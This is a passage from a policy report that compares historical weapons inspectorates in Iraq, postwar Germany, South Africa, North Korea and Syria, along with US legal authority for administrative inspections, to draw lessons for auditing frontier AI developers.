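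These signs strongly suggested that the Iraqis had deliberately concealed something, but gave little indication of what. Officials of a violent and corrupt government had many things to hide besides weapons. The burned binders in one vault, for example, seemed to have held financial and intelligence records.

### Detained scientists and a detained president

Duelfer came to regard the Iraqis who had worked on the programmes as the group's best source. The coalition held many senior figures at Camp Cropper, a detention centre at the airport. The military normally has professional interrogators question prisoners, often about enemy positions and plans. Few of them knew much about Iraq or its weapons, so the group tried to have an expert in the room. The head of its missile team, a British former UN inspector, could tell quickly when an engineer was lying.

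The detainees had reasons to distort their answers. They could be prosecuted for what they admitted, and Saddam's supporters might kill them after their release for cooperating. They mixed freely in the camp, so they could compare questions and agree on a story. They also tended to blame the dead, especially Saddam's son Qusay and son-in-law Hussein Kamel. Honest witnesses could be wrong too, because Saddam told his officials so little that many very senior Iraqis did not know before the war whether Iraq possessed banned weapons.

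Some scientists remained free on condition that they came in for questioning. Duelfer writes that most were willing at first, but that the scientists began to avoid the group after American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial. A government that wants engineers to explain what they did has to decide early whether it also intends to punish them.

After his capture in December 2003, Saddam talked to a single FBI agent, an Arab-American who had investigated homicides. They spent several hours together every day for several months, and Saddam had to go through the agent for anything he wanted. The agent offered him no reward for talking, but Saddam cared about his place in history and knew that his former ministers were giving their own versions of events. He let slip some of his ambitions during a conversation about what women find attractive in men. The group then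 tested his account against those of his ministers. Duelfer considers this the best check the group had on why Saddam made his decisions.

This access seriously harmed the detainees. ACLU's *Iraq Survey Group Chart* (2004), an internal list of prisoners, gives reasons for possibly releasing people whom the group presumed to have no intelligence value, so a person's freedom could depend partly on whether investigators still had questions. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) reports that Duelfer's final addenda criticised "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators, found that the coalition had often detained the wrong people, and estimated that 105 scientists and officials were still in custody. Duelfer wrote that he no longer needed them for the weapons inquiry.

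### Empty sites and intact accounts

Before the war, American agencies had listed more than 500 places that might be connected to banned weapons. Senator Carl Levin said in October 2004 that the group had visited 1,200 suspect sites (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). Looters had emptied or wrecked most of the locations that UN inspectors used to monitor, sometimes leaving only a concrete slab. Iraq also had about 130 large ammunition depots, where it had often stored unmarked chemical shells among ordinary ones. In October 2003 the group had yet to examine about 120 of these depots.

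The group could not search everywhere, so it looked for signs of production as well as for weapons. Kay told the Senate committee that if weapons were not in the obvious places, investigators asked whether anyone had made them, who had done so, and where the ingredients had come from. When they could find neither producers nor supplies, Kay concluded that large stockpiles were highly unlikely to have existed.

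The argument is strong for large stockpiles, which need factories and many workers, and weak for small ones. One scientist had kept 97 vials at home, including a live strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. AI auditors would find a similar difference between a large training run, which requires many chips, much electricity and a team of engineers, and changes to a finished model, which a few people could make with far fewer resources.

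The group had better evidence about money. The oil ministry's records had survived in good order, and the group put together a team to analyse them. Since 1996 the UN had let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other civilian goods, and Iraqi officials had found ways to profit from the scheme. The CIA report estimates that Iraq's revenues from it grew from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. Saddam sold oil cheaply to people and countries that might help him end sanctions, and he spent some of his income on rebuilding the state arms industry. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) traced the purchases through ministries, front companies and foreign banks, and listed suppliers by country.

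These accounts were probably more reliable than the interviews, because clerks had kept them so that the government could collect its money.

### A chart fifteen feet long

Duelfer's staff combined their findings on a fifteen-foot timeline. They plotted Saddam's clear decisions about weapons alongside the wars, Security Council votes and changes in oil income of the same months. Twice a week, people from the different teams met to discuss what he had been trying to achieve. Saddam's FBI interviewer regularly joined the analysis.

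In the summer of 1991, for example, a large foreign army was still near Iraq, the end of sanctions depended on disarmament, and UN inspectors had just caught Iraq cheating. By setting these events side by side, the group could explain why Saddam would destroy his existing weapons, keep some equipment that could pass as civilian, and admit nothing about his biological programme. In 1998, by contrast, Iraq's oil income was rising and the Security Council was divided, so he had less to gain from cooperating with inspectors.

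A timeline helps investigators notice that two events coincided, but they still need a document or a witness to show that one led to the other. The same would apply to an auditor who found that a company had shortened its safety tests a week after a competitor released a new model.

### What the group concluded and what it left open

The group concluded that Saddam gave up his stockpiles in 1991 to get sanctions lifted. In its account, he wanted to keep his scientists' knowledge and be able to produce weapons again once sanctions ended, and to deter Iran, he let others believe he might still have some. Warner told the Senate committee that Iraq could have made mustard gas within three to six months and nerve agents within two years.

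The evidence about Saddam's plans was weaker than the evidence about stockpiles. Senior officials were convinced that he would restart the programmes, but no document recorded such a plan. Duelfer argues that analysts should not have expected to find one, because Saddam left many sensitive decisions unwritten and his ministers survived by guessing what he wanted. This is plausible, but it means that the lack of documents could never count against the conclusion that he intended to restart them. The growing arms budget is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a government rebuilding its ordinary forces. Auditors could have the same trouble at a company whose staff know what the chief executive wants without being told.

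Some early findings did not last. In October 2003 Kay told Congress that nothing ruled out a biological purpose for two trailers that troops had found in northern Iraq. In January 2004 he told the Senate committee he believed most intelligence analysts no longer thought the trailers were for biological weapons. A week earlier, Vice President Dick Cheney had called them "conclusive evidence" of weapons programmes.

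Kay predicted that the investigation would end in "unresolvable ambiguity", largely because of the looting. In addenda to the report that the CIA published in 2005, Duelfer still could not settle whether Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war. He thought it very unlikely that a mobile biological laboratory remained undiscovered, but did not rule it out. The group also listed as unresolved what had happened to Iraq's collection of bacterial cultures. In the main report, Duelfer suggests that where his staff wrote that they had found no evidence, it might be more accurate to say that they had recognised none.

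### Allied teams in Germany, 1943 to 1947

Sixty years earlier, the United States and Britain had sent investigators into Europe behind their advancing armies. The best known was the Alsos mission, which the Americans set up in late 1943 to find out whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. The army, the navy, the American bomb project and the government's wartime science office all took part. Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, commanded the mission, and Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, became its scientific head in 1944. Goudsmit knew many German physicists personally but had not worked on the American bomb, so he could have told the Germans little about it if captured.

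Alsos worked from lists of scientists and laboratories that it had drawn up in advance. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German nuclear project, including informal letters between colleagues. Goudsmit writes in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that he concluded from the papers that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to having one.

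The following April, the mission took apart an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany. It also dug up uranium the physicists had buried in a field and recovered research papers from a cesspool. Britain then held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it. Their disbelief was stronger evidence of how far they had got than answers to an interrogator would have been. Even so, historians still argue about what Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, had understood.

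Other teams were interested in almost all of German science and industry. From the summer of 1944, the Combined Intelligence Objectives Subcommittee (CIOS) compiled lists of targets from requests by British and American departments. Army units called T-Forces (T for "target") seized these places and guarded them until specialists arrived, many of them civilians from industry. The coalition in Iraq had too few soldiers to do this. After the joint Allied command closed in July 1945, a British committee and an occupation agency called FIAT took over much of CIOS's work. FIAT closed in 1947.

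The Allies wanted to disarm Germany and acquire its technology, and they often used the same people for both. In April 1945 Alsos and its British partners removed about a thousand tonnes of uranium ore from a plant at Stassfurt, which kept it from the Soviet army and added to the Western Allies' supply. T-Forces helped ship machinery to Britain. The United States brought over more than 1,500 German specialists in a programme that became known as Paperclip, and officials played down the Nazi records of some of them. British and American agencies also published large numbers of reports on German industrial processes, which any competitor could read.

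A German chemist who explained a process to such a team could not know whether he was helping to disarm his country or giving away his employer's trade secrets. AI developers would have a similar worry about an audit body staffed by defence and intelligence agencies, since those agencies might want to use the training methods they were inspecting.

### Access through occupation

None of these units needed a warrant or the consent of the governments they were investigating. The occupying armies held the buildings, the archives and many of the people. They could lock up a scientist for months and take a ministry's files without asking a court.

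Even so, according to the CIA report, the Iraq Survey Group's ability to gather information was "in most ways more limited" than that of the UN inspectors. The war had given the group access but had also reduced many sites to rubble. From about November 2003 investigators could not easily travel without armoured cars and military escorts, and four soldiers died while protecting the group's staff. After Iraq regained its sovereignty on 28 June 2004, the group also began consulting the new Iraqi government about its work.

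Kay saw one clear advantage over the UN inspectors. Iraqis told the group about things they had hidden from the UN, because Saddam could no longer punish them for talking. Many, however, feared prosecution or the insurgents instead.

An AI audit body would investigate companies that were still operating, with their records mostly intact and their lawyers present. It could not and should not detain engineers for months until they talked. But it could visit a data centre without an armed escort and interview the same engineer again a year later, which the investigators in Iraq could rarely count on doing.

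### Lost expertise

The end of UN inspections in 1998 hurt the Iraq Survey Group before the group began work. During the 1990s, American analysts had relied on UNSCOM's data, which was more detailed than anything else they received, and had built few sources of their own. Much of the government's knowledge of Iraq faded after the inspectors left. The group recovered some of that knowledge by hiring former inspectors. Some had known the Iraqi scientists for more than ten years, which made them much harder to deceive.

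The unit then had trouble keeping what its staff learned. Analysts typically stayed only a couple of months, because the work was dangerous and unpleasant, and left when they had begun to understand their subject. Their successors asked the same detainees the same questions. Contractors usually stayed longer than career analysts, but only the chaplain served from the beginning until the drafting of the report.

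Alsos disbanded in October 1945, and Goudsmit went back to physics. Its files remained, but later readers could no longer take questions about them to a team that had seen the laboratories and knew the scientists.

The Iraq Survey Group stopped visiting sites in November 2004 because of the violence. The following spring, Duelfer wrote that the investigation had "gone as far as feasible", according to the Associated Press' *CIA's Final Report* (2005). According to his addenda, staff were still translating tapes of meetings Saddam had chaired, and needed at least several more months to summarise the remaining documents. The group had also prepared a plan for investigating alleged transfers of weapons abroad, in case somebody could carry it out when Iraq was safer.

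Duelfer expected reports of hidden weapons to continue, most of them scams or mistakes, and left it to local authorities to decide which ones deserved attention. He expected a few to be real, since the group had found some old chemical munitions from before 1990. The Black Vault's *Iraq & Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an archive of declassified documents, includes *Chemical Weapons Continue to be Recovered*, an American assessment from April 2006 of chemical munitions recovered in Iraq since May 2004.

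## Permanent inspectorates under treaty

Two international inspectorates, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have worked for decades under treaties that governments chose to join, whereas the investigators in Germany and Iraq left when their missions ended. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants, most of them private, since 1997. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Like a standing audit body, both inspectorates mostly examine lawful activity and return to the same places year after year.

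### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check that they comply, under arrangements called safeguards.

A state first declares all its nuclear material and where it is. The operator of each plant then submits regular inventories. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, these list the type, quantity, form and location of everything in the plant, and any changes since the last inventory.

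Inspectors check the lists with a sum much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 400, ships 380 and finds 117 at the end, 3 kilograms are missing. The difference is rarely zero, because uranium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to decide whether residue and measurement error can explain the gap.

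Inspectors weigh and sample material on site, compare the building with its declared layout, and read the operator's accounting records. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material or opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

Finally, IAEA analysts evaluate each state as a whole about once a year. They compare what the government reported, what inspectors found, and information from other sources, including other governments. According to Krawec, a database collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item by hand. She thinks the system works because the agency compares these sources. She suggests that AI developers could file similar inventories of the hardware in their data centres, but considers this unlikely soon because no international body has the power to demand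 them. A national government could require them by law.

### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the places that governments had declared. Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. They could confirm that the items Iraq declared were correct, but not that the declaration was complete. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA officials recall debating whether a correct declaration implied a complete one and deciding that it did not.

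In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research, the factories that make parts for centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They may also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

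*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure of safeguards in countries with the protocol, while the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered violations. A government that wants to hide violations can also decline to sign the protocol.

### North Korea, 1993

Even under the older agreements, the IAEA could demand a "special inspection" of a place the state had not declared. It tried this in North Korea, which had told inspectors that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. During an ordinary inspection, they took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it, and the two did not match. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the analysis suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.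 American intelligence had found two camouflaged sites that seemed to hold more waste, and samples from them might have settled the question.

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought would be "less dramatic". When that failed, it sent a mission to Pyongyang in January 1993. On 9 February its director general, Hans Blix, formally demanded access to both sites. The IAEA reported that North Korea offered to go on discussing the inconsistencies but would not let inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, noted at the time that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

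In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting IAEA inspectors choose rods to test, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how it had run the reactor in the past. A deal with the United States that October froze its nuclear plants under IAEA monitoring. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras in December 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

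The inspectors had detected the false declaration with a few samples, but they could not force the government to give them access. Kelley argues that the IAEA has since effectively forfeited its right to special inspections by not using it. He counts only two minor exceptions in about fifty years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency instead asks for "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary. These avoid diplomatic crises but depend on the goodwill of a government under suspicion. An AI audit body could avoid this problem by making unannounced visits to every developer from the start, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

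### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Its first declaration listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel some research reactors or make a bomb. It did not mention that the government had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, because the treaty did not require members to describe programmes they had ended.

The IAEA's members asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors therefore had to work out how much uranium the country's enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s. Weighing the ingots in the store was not enough, because every declared ingot would have had the right weight even if South Africa had hidden part of its uranium elsewhere.

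The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the inspectors began. South Africa offered the operating records of its Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant, and figures for imported uranium. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s, and the inspectors could not have done the work without them.

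One of the inspectors recalls in the PNNL interviews that they recreated 15 years of operations "with hand calculators". He never doubted that the records were genuine, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had written them. The agency also had the records tested. South Africa let the team take a few samples abroad, and experts from several countries, including some from the FBI, dated the ink and paper and all reached the same result.

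Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that bombs and most reactors need. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves a large amount of depleted uranium, which still contains some. The quantities should balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

The inspectors' figures did not balance. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said this was because the plant's managers considered the depleted uranium almost worthless and had never measured it accurately (Stumpf, 1995). It filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did. For example, if 700 kilograms of uranium-235 enter a plant, and 200 end up in the product and 500 in the depleted uranium, a 5 per cent error in measuring the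 depleted uranium comes to 25 kilograms, about as much as the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

Stumpf stood to benefit from an innocent explanation, so the inspectors looked for evidence that did not depend on the depleted uranium. They compared the declared output with the electricity the plant had used, when each section had run, and the records of what went in and came out. All three agreed with one another and with the declaration. In September 1992 the team reported both the discrepancy and its finding of "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

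Team members visited four more times and went through thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to this plant. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA's next report, says the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and calls it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy, so outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement.

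### What South Africa had left out

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, says in the PNNL interviews that he was relieved, because the country had too much highly enriched uranium for its one research reactor and the inspectors would otherwise have had to say so themselves.

The inspectors had already come close to other evidence in 1992, when they followed a tip to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a corrugated-metal building there, which their hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The team reported no evidence of nuclear tests, and South Africa had in fact never carried one out. But it had dug two shafts for a test at Vastrap, and Stumpf says it later put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of them. This was probably the building the inspectors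 saw.

On 17 March, De Klerk's government had ordered officials to destroy the weapons documents, and they finished the day before his speech. The inspectors used what was left, matching the serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbook for each bomb. They also traced the highly enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the state arms company and back, and found that all of it had been returned. They could not trace the natural and depleted uranium this way because neither organisation had recorded the transfers.

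South Africa offered access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", in Stumpf's words. Kelley, the team's only expert on weapons design, needed about 30 working days in the country to investigate the bombs. The two sides had agreed in advance that inspectors would not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent a conclusion. The limit on asking about suppliers did remove a useful check, since suppliers' records had exposed Iraq's biological programme.

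Cooperation made the work much faster, and inspectors could follow up a doubt the next day instead of negotiating for months. However, the cooperative government had still kept quiet about its bombs for a year and a half. The operators' records are a better reason to believe the uranium figures than the government's cooperation, because they were written to run a plant, years before anyone expected an inspection.

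South Africa cooperated because it wanted other countries to accept it again. Even so, Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure during the investigation, and thought the pressure could have derailed the process under other circumstances.

Once the cross-checks were complete, South African officials and inspectors burned truckloads of weapons records in the desert so that nobody could use them again. The IAEA then lost many of its own records. Perricos gave his notes to Blix's office and does not know what became of them. Kelley writes that the agency mislaid its daily files on South Africa in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. Despite having a permanent staff and building, the agency can no longer repeat or fully explain one of its most successful investigations.

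### Inspecting private chemical plants

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. The convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to bulk industrial products such as phosgene. Companies report their production to their government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors also visit some plants that make none of the listed chemicals but have equipment that could make them.

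For a plant on the middle list, the government gets at least 48 hours' notice and the inspection lasts up to four days. For a plant that makes bulk chemicals, the government gets five days' notice and the inspection normally takes one day. Inspectors tour the plant with government escorts, compare its records with the declaration, and may take samples. They check whether the company made what it declared and look for any sign of a nerve agent or another banned product. US federal law requires private plants to admit them.

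Chemical companies worried about revealing their recipes, and their trade associations helped negotiate the rules. The result was managed access, which the convention sets out most fully for inspections at short notice. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If they withhold something, the government must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. The instrument that analyses samples can run in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention, so an inspector can rule out sarin without learning how the company makes its pesticide.

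### The challenge inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Once the inspectors arrive, the government can negotiate over the perimeter and access, but it must let them inside within 108 hours.

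No state is known to have made such a demand since the convention came into force in 1997. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that such rights go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose letting unusual patterns in computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but this is impossible to measure because nobody has ever carried one out.

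### Syria and the question of who did it

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, and by 2024 they had raised 26 problems and resolved seven of them.

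Reports of further attacks, many with chlorine, led the OPCW to create a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014. It too could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for using mustard gas.

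In October 2017 investigators from the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism were about to report on a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. On 24 October Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of their mandate. Two days later the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia criticised their methods and pointed out that they had not visited the town, a journey they had considered too dangerous. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the body closed.

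No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. The following year, the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Investigators had been able to do the technical work all along, but for years a single government could stop them from naming anyone. If one minister could end an AI audit body's mandate, a developer with friends in government might protect itself by having the mandate ended.

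### What sixty years of agreements provide for

Researchers have used a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University to look for wider patterns. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the mechanisms by who inspects and by whether the agreement has two parties or more than two. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties.

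| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among several parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An institution, new or existing | 5% | 47% |

Two governments can inspect each other. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A hundred governments could hardly organise mutual inspections, so treaties with many members tend to use a common inspectorate.

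Chennery and colleagues find that institutions more often have the right to look around a whole area, while states that inspect each other concentrate on particular items, such as one type of missile. Institutions carry out only 21 per cent of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that allow a challenge. They also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states do, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

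*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores agreements from 0 to 100 on verification strength. START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements with many members had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, which readers can change in an online tool.

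All three analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of their percentages rest on very few cases. The database records what agreements allow, which can differ greatly from what inspectors do. For example, the OPCW's challenge inspection is a very strong right on paper. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" of AI, but the comparison with two-party treaties is loose. American and Soviet inspectors tolerated each other partly because each side was inspecting the other, whereas an AI developer would have no right to inspect the government.

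### The precedents side by side

| Body | Legal basis | Mandate | Access | Staff | Reported to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM and IAEA Action Team (Iraq) | Security Council resolutions after a lost war | Find and eliminate banned weapons, then monitor | Any site, record or person on paper, with frequent obstruction | Many experts on loan from governments | Security Council | Inspectors left in 1998; UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM |
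| UNMOVIC (Iraq) | Security Council resolutions | Settle open questions and monitor | Any site, including palaces, from late 2002 | UN employees | Security Council | Left before the 2003 invasion; the Council closed it in 2007 |
| Iraq Survey Group | Military occupation | Explain what became of Iraq's programmes | Captured files, sites and prisoners | About 1,600, mostly from American, British and Australian agencies | Pentagon and head of US intelligence | Last findings in 2005 |
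| Alsos, CIOS and FIAT (Germany) | Military occupation | Investigate the German bomb project, science and industry | Seized sites, papers and people | Soldiers, scientists and industry specialists | American and British departments | Alsos disbanded in 1945, FIAT in 1947 |
| IAEA safeguards | NPT and an agreement with each state | Confirm peaceful use of nuclear material | Declared sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | International civil servants | IAEA board, which can go to the Security Council | Continues |
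| IAEA team in South Africa | Safeguards agreement and an invitation | Check completeness, later also the dismantled bombs | Any place on request; no questions on suppliers or delivery systems | IAEA staff, with one exception | IAEA board and member states | Favourable findings in 1993, then ordinary safeguards |
| OPCW inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | Check declarations and the absence of weapons | Declared plants, with managed access | About 100 inspectors | OPCW Executive Council | Continues |
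| Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria) | Security Council resolution | Name those who used chemical weapons | Samples, witnesses and records, often from outside the attack site | UN and OPCW experts | Security Council | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017 |
| Investigation and Identification Team (Syria) | Vote of OPCW members | Name those who used chemical weapons | Evidence from outside Syria, which refused to cooperate | OPCW staff | OPCW Executive Council and UN | Fourth report in 2024 |

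### Companies are not defeated states, and software can be copied

Iraq and Germany accepted inspectors because they had lost wars, while AI developers are lawful businesses. This difference is a good reason not to copy the powers of the inspectors in Iraq, but it matters much less for a comparison with the IAEA or the OPCW, which inspect power stations and pesticide plants in countries that joined a treaty in peacetime. A government also has more power over a company than the IAEA had over North Korea, because a judge can order a company to open a building and fine it if it refuses, which no court could do to Pyongyang.

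Copying is a harder problem. The IAEA can account for uranium because each kilogram can be in only one place, but someone who copies a model's parameters leaves the original where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that inspectors who detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning".

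Nobody can copy the chips that trained a model, and each chip can do only so many calculations in an hour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making such chips, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Checking a developer's chips against its declared training runs would thus work much like checking South Africa's electricity use against its uranium production.

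Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Daley is less confident. Better methods let developers get more from the same chips, and a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation on each answer.

Other differences would make AI inspections harder than nuclear or chemical ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every year or two. They would also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is less clear-cut than testing for sarin. Baker still thinks governments could make the main problems of verifying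 AI treaties about as manageable as the nuclear ones if they spend years preparing, including by developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what they compute. He considers only rules for large-scale training.

Copying of models is less of a problem for a body that audits how a company trained its model than for one that tries to stop a weapon from spreading, because a stolen copy does not change which data the developer used or whether it ran its safety tests on time. Auditors could also make exact copies of the relevant logs and keep them for decades, which would have prevented the IAEA's loss of records in South Africa. But anyone who stole the auditors' copies would learn a lot about how to build the model, so developers would have good reason to ask how the government planned to keep those copies secure.

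## Legal authority over private developers

Officials need a law that gives them the power to inspect an AI company. In the United States they also have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects offices and data centres as well as homes. A company can let them in. If it refuses, they can order it to hand over records or ask a judge for a warrant to enter. In a few industries they can enter without a warrant.

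### Orders to hand over records

The Supreme Court set the modern standard for such orders in 1950, in United States v. Morton Salt. A court had told a group of salt producers to stop colluding, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, demanded detailed reports to check whether they had obeyed. The producers refused, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It said that an agency may investigate a company's compliance with the law even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", provided that the inquiry falls within the agency's legal authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

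This standard would suit an audit body, because the body would mostly check companies it did not suspect of anything. Congress would first have to give it the authority, and the body would have to make its demands specific. A judge might well reject a demand for everything about how OpenAI trained a model, but a demand for the graders' code and the scheduling logs of all June training runs with live internet access would be much easier to defend.

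Subpoenas, the most common orders of this kind, can also require a person to testify. An engineer who fears prosecution can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment. A company has no such right, so it must hand over its records even if they incriminate it.

Subpoenas are slow because an agency normally has to ask a court to enforce one, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad. The company's lawyers then choose which files match the request. An auditor who suspected that a company was about to delete its logs would need a faster way to get them.

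### Warrants for routine inspections

In 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to search Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. He told the owner that no one had complained and that the business had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant, and in 1978, in Marshall v. Barlow's, the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one.

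But the Court made the warrant easy to get. Police searching a house must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. For an administrative warrant, OSHA only has to show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. It can apply without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

The law that created OSHA also lets inspectors question employees in private and makes it a crime to tip off a company about an inspection without permission. An audit body could use both provisions. The UN inspectors in Iraq had no comparable way to punish the officials who radioed ahead to warn of inspections.

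There are so few frontier developers that an audit body could use a simple neutral plan, such as visiting each one three times a year on randomly chosen dates. This would also protect developers from political pressure. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials with too much discretion over AI companies will probably use it arbitrarily. It is mainly about the power to shut down models, but a president could also harass a company by sending inspectors every week.

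### Industries that officials can enter without a warrant

The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in what it calls closely regulated industries. In the leading case, New York v. Burger (1987), the Court upheld a search of a Brooklyn junkyard, where police inspecting under a state law on vehicle dismantlers had found stolen cars and parts. The Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

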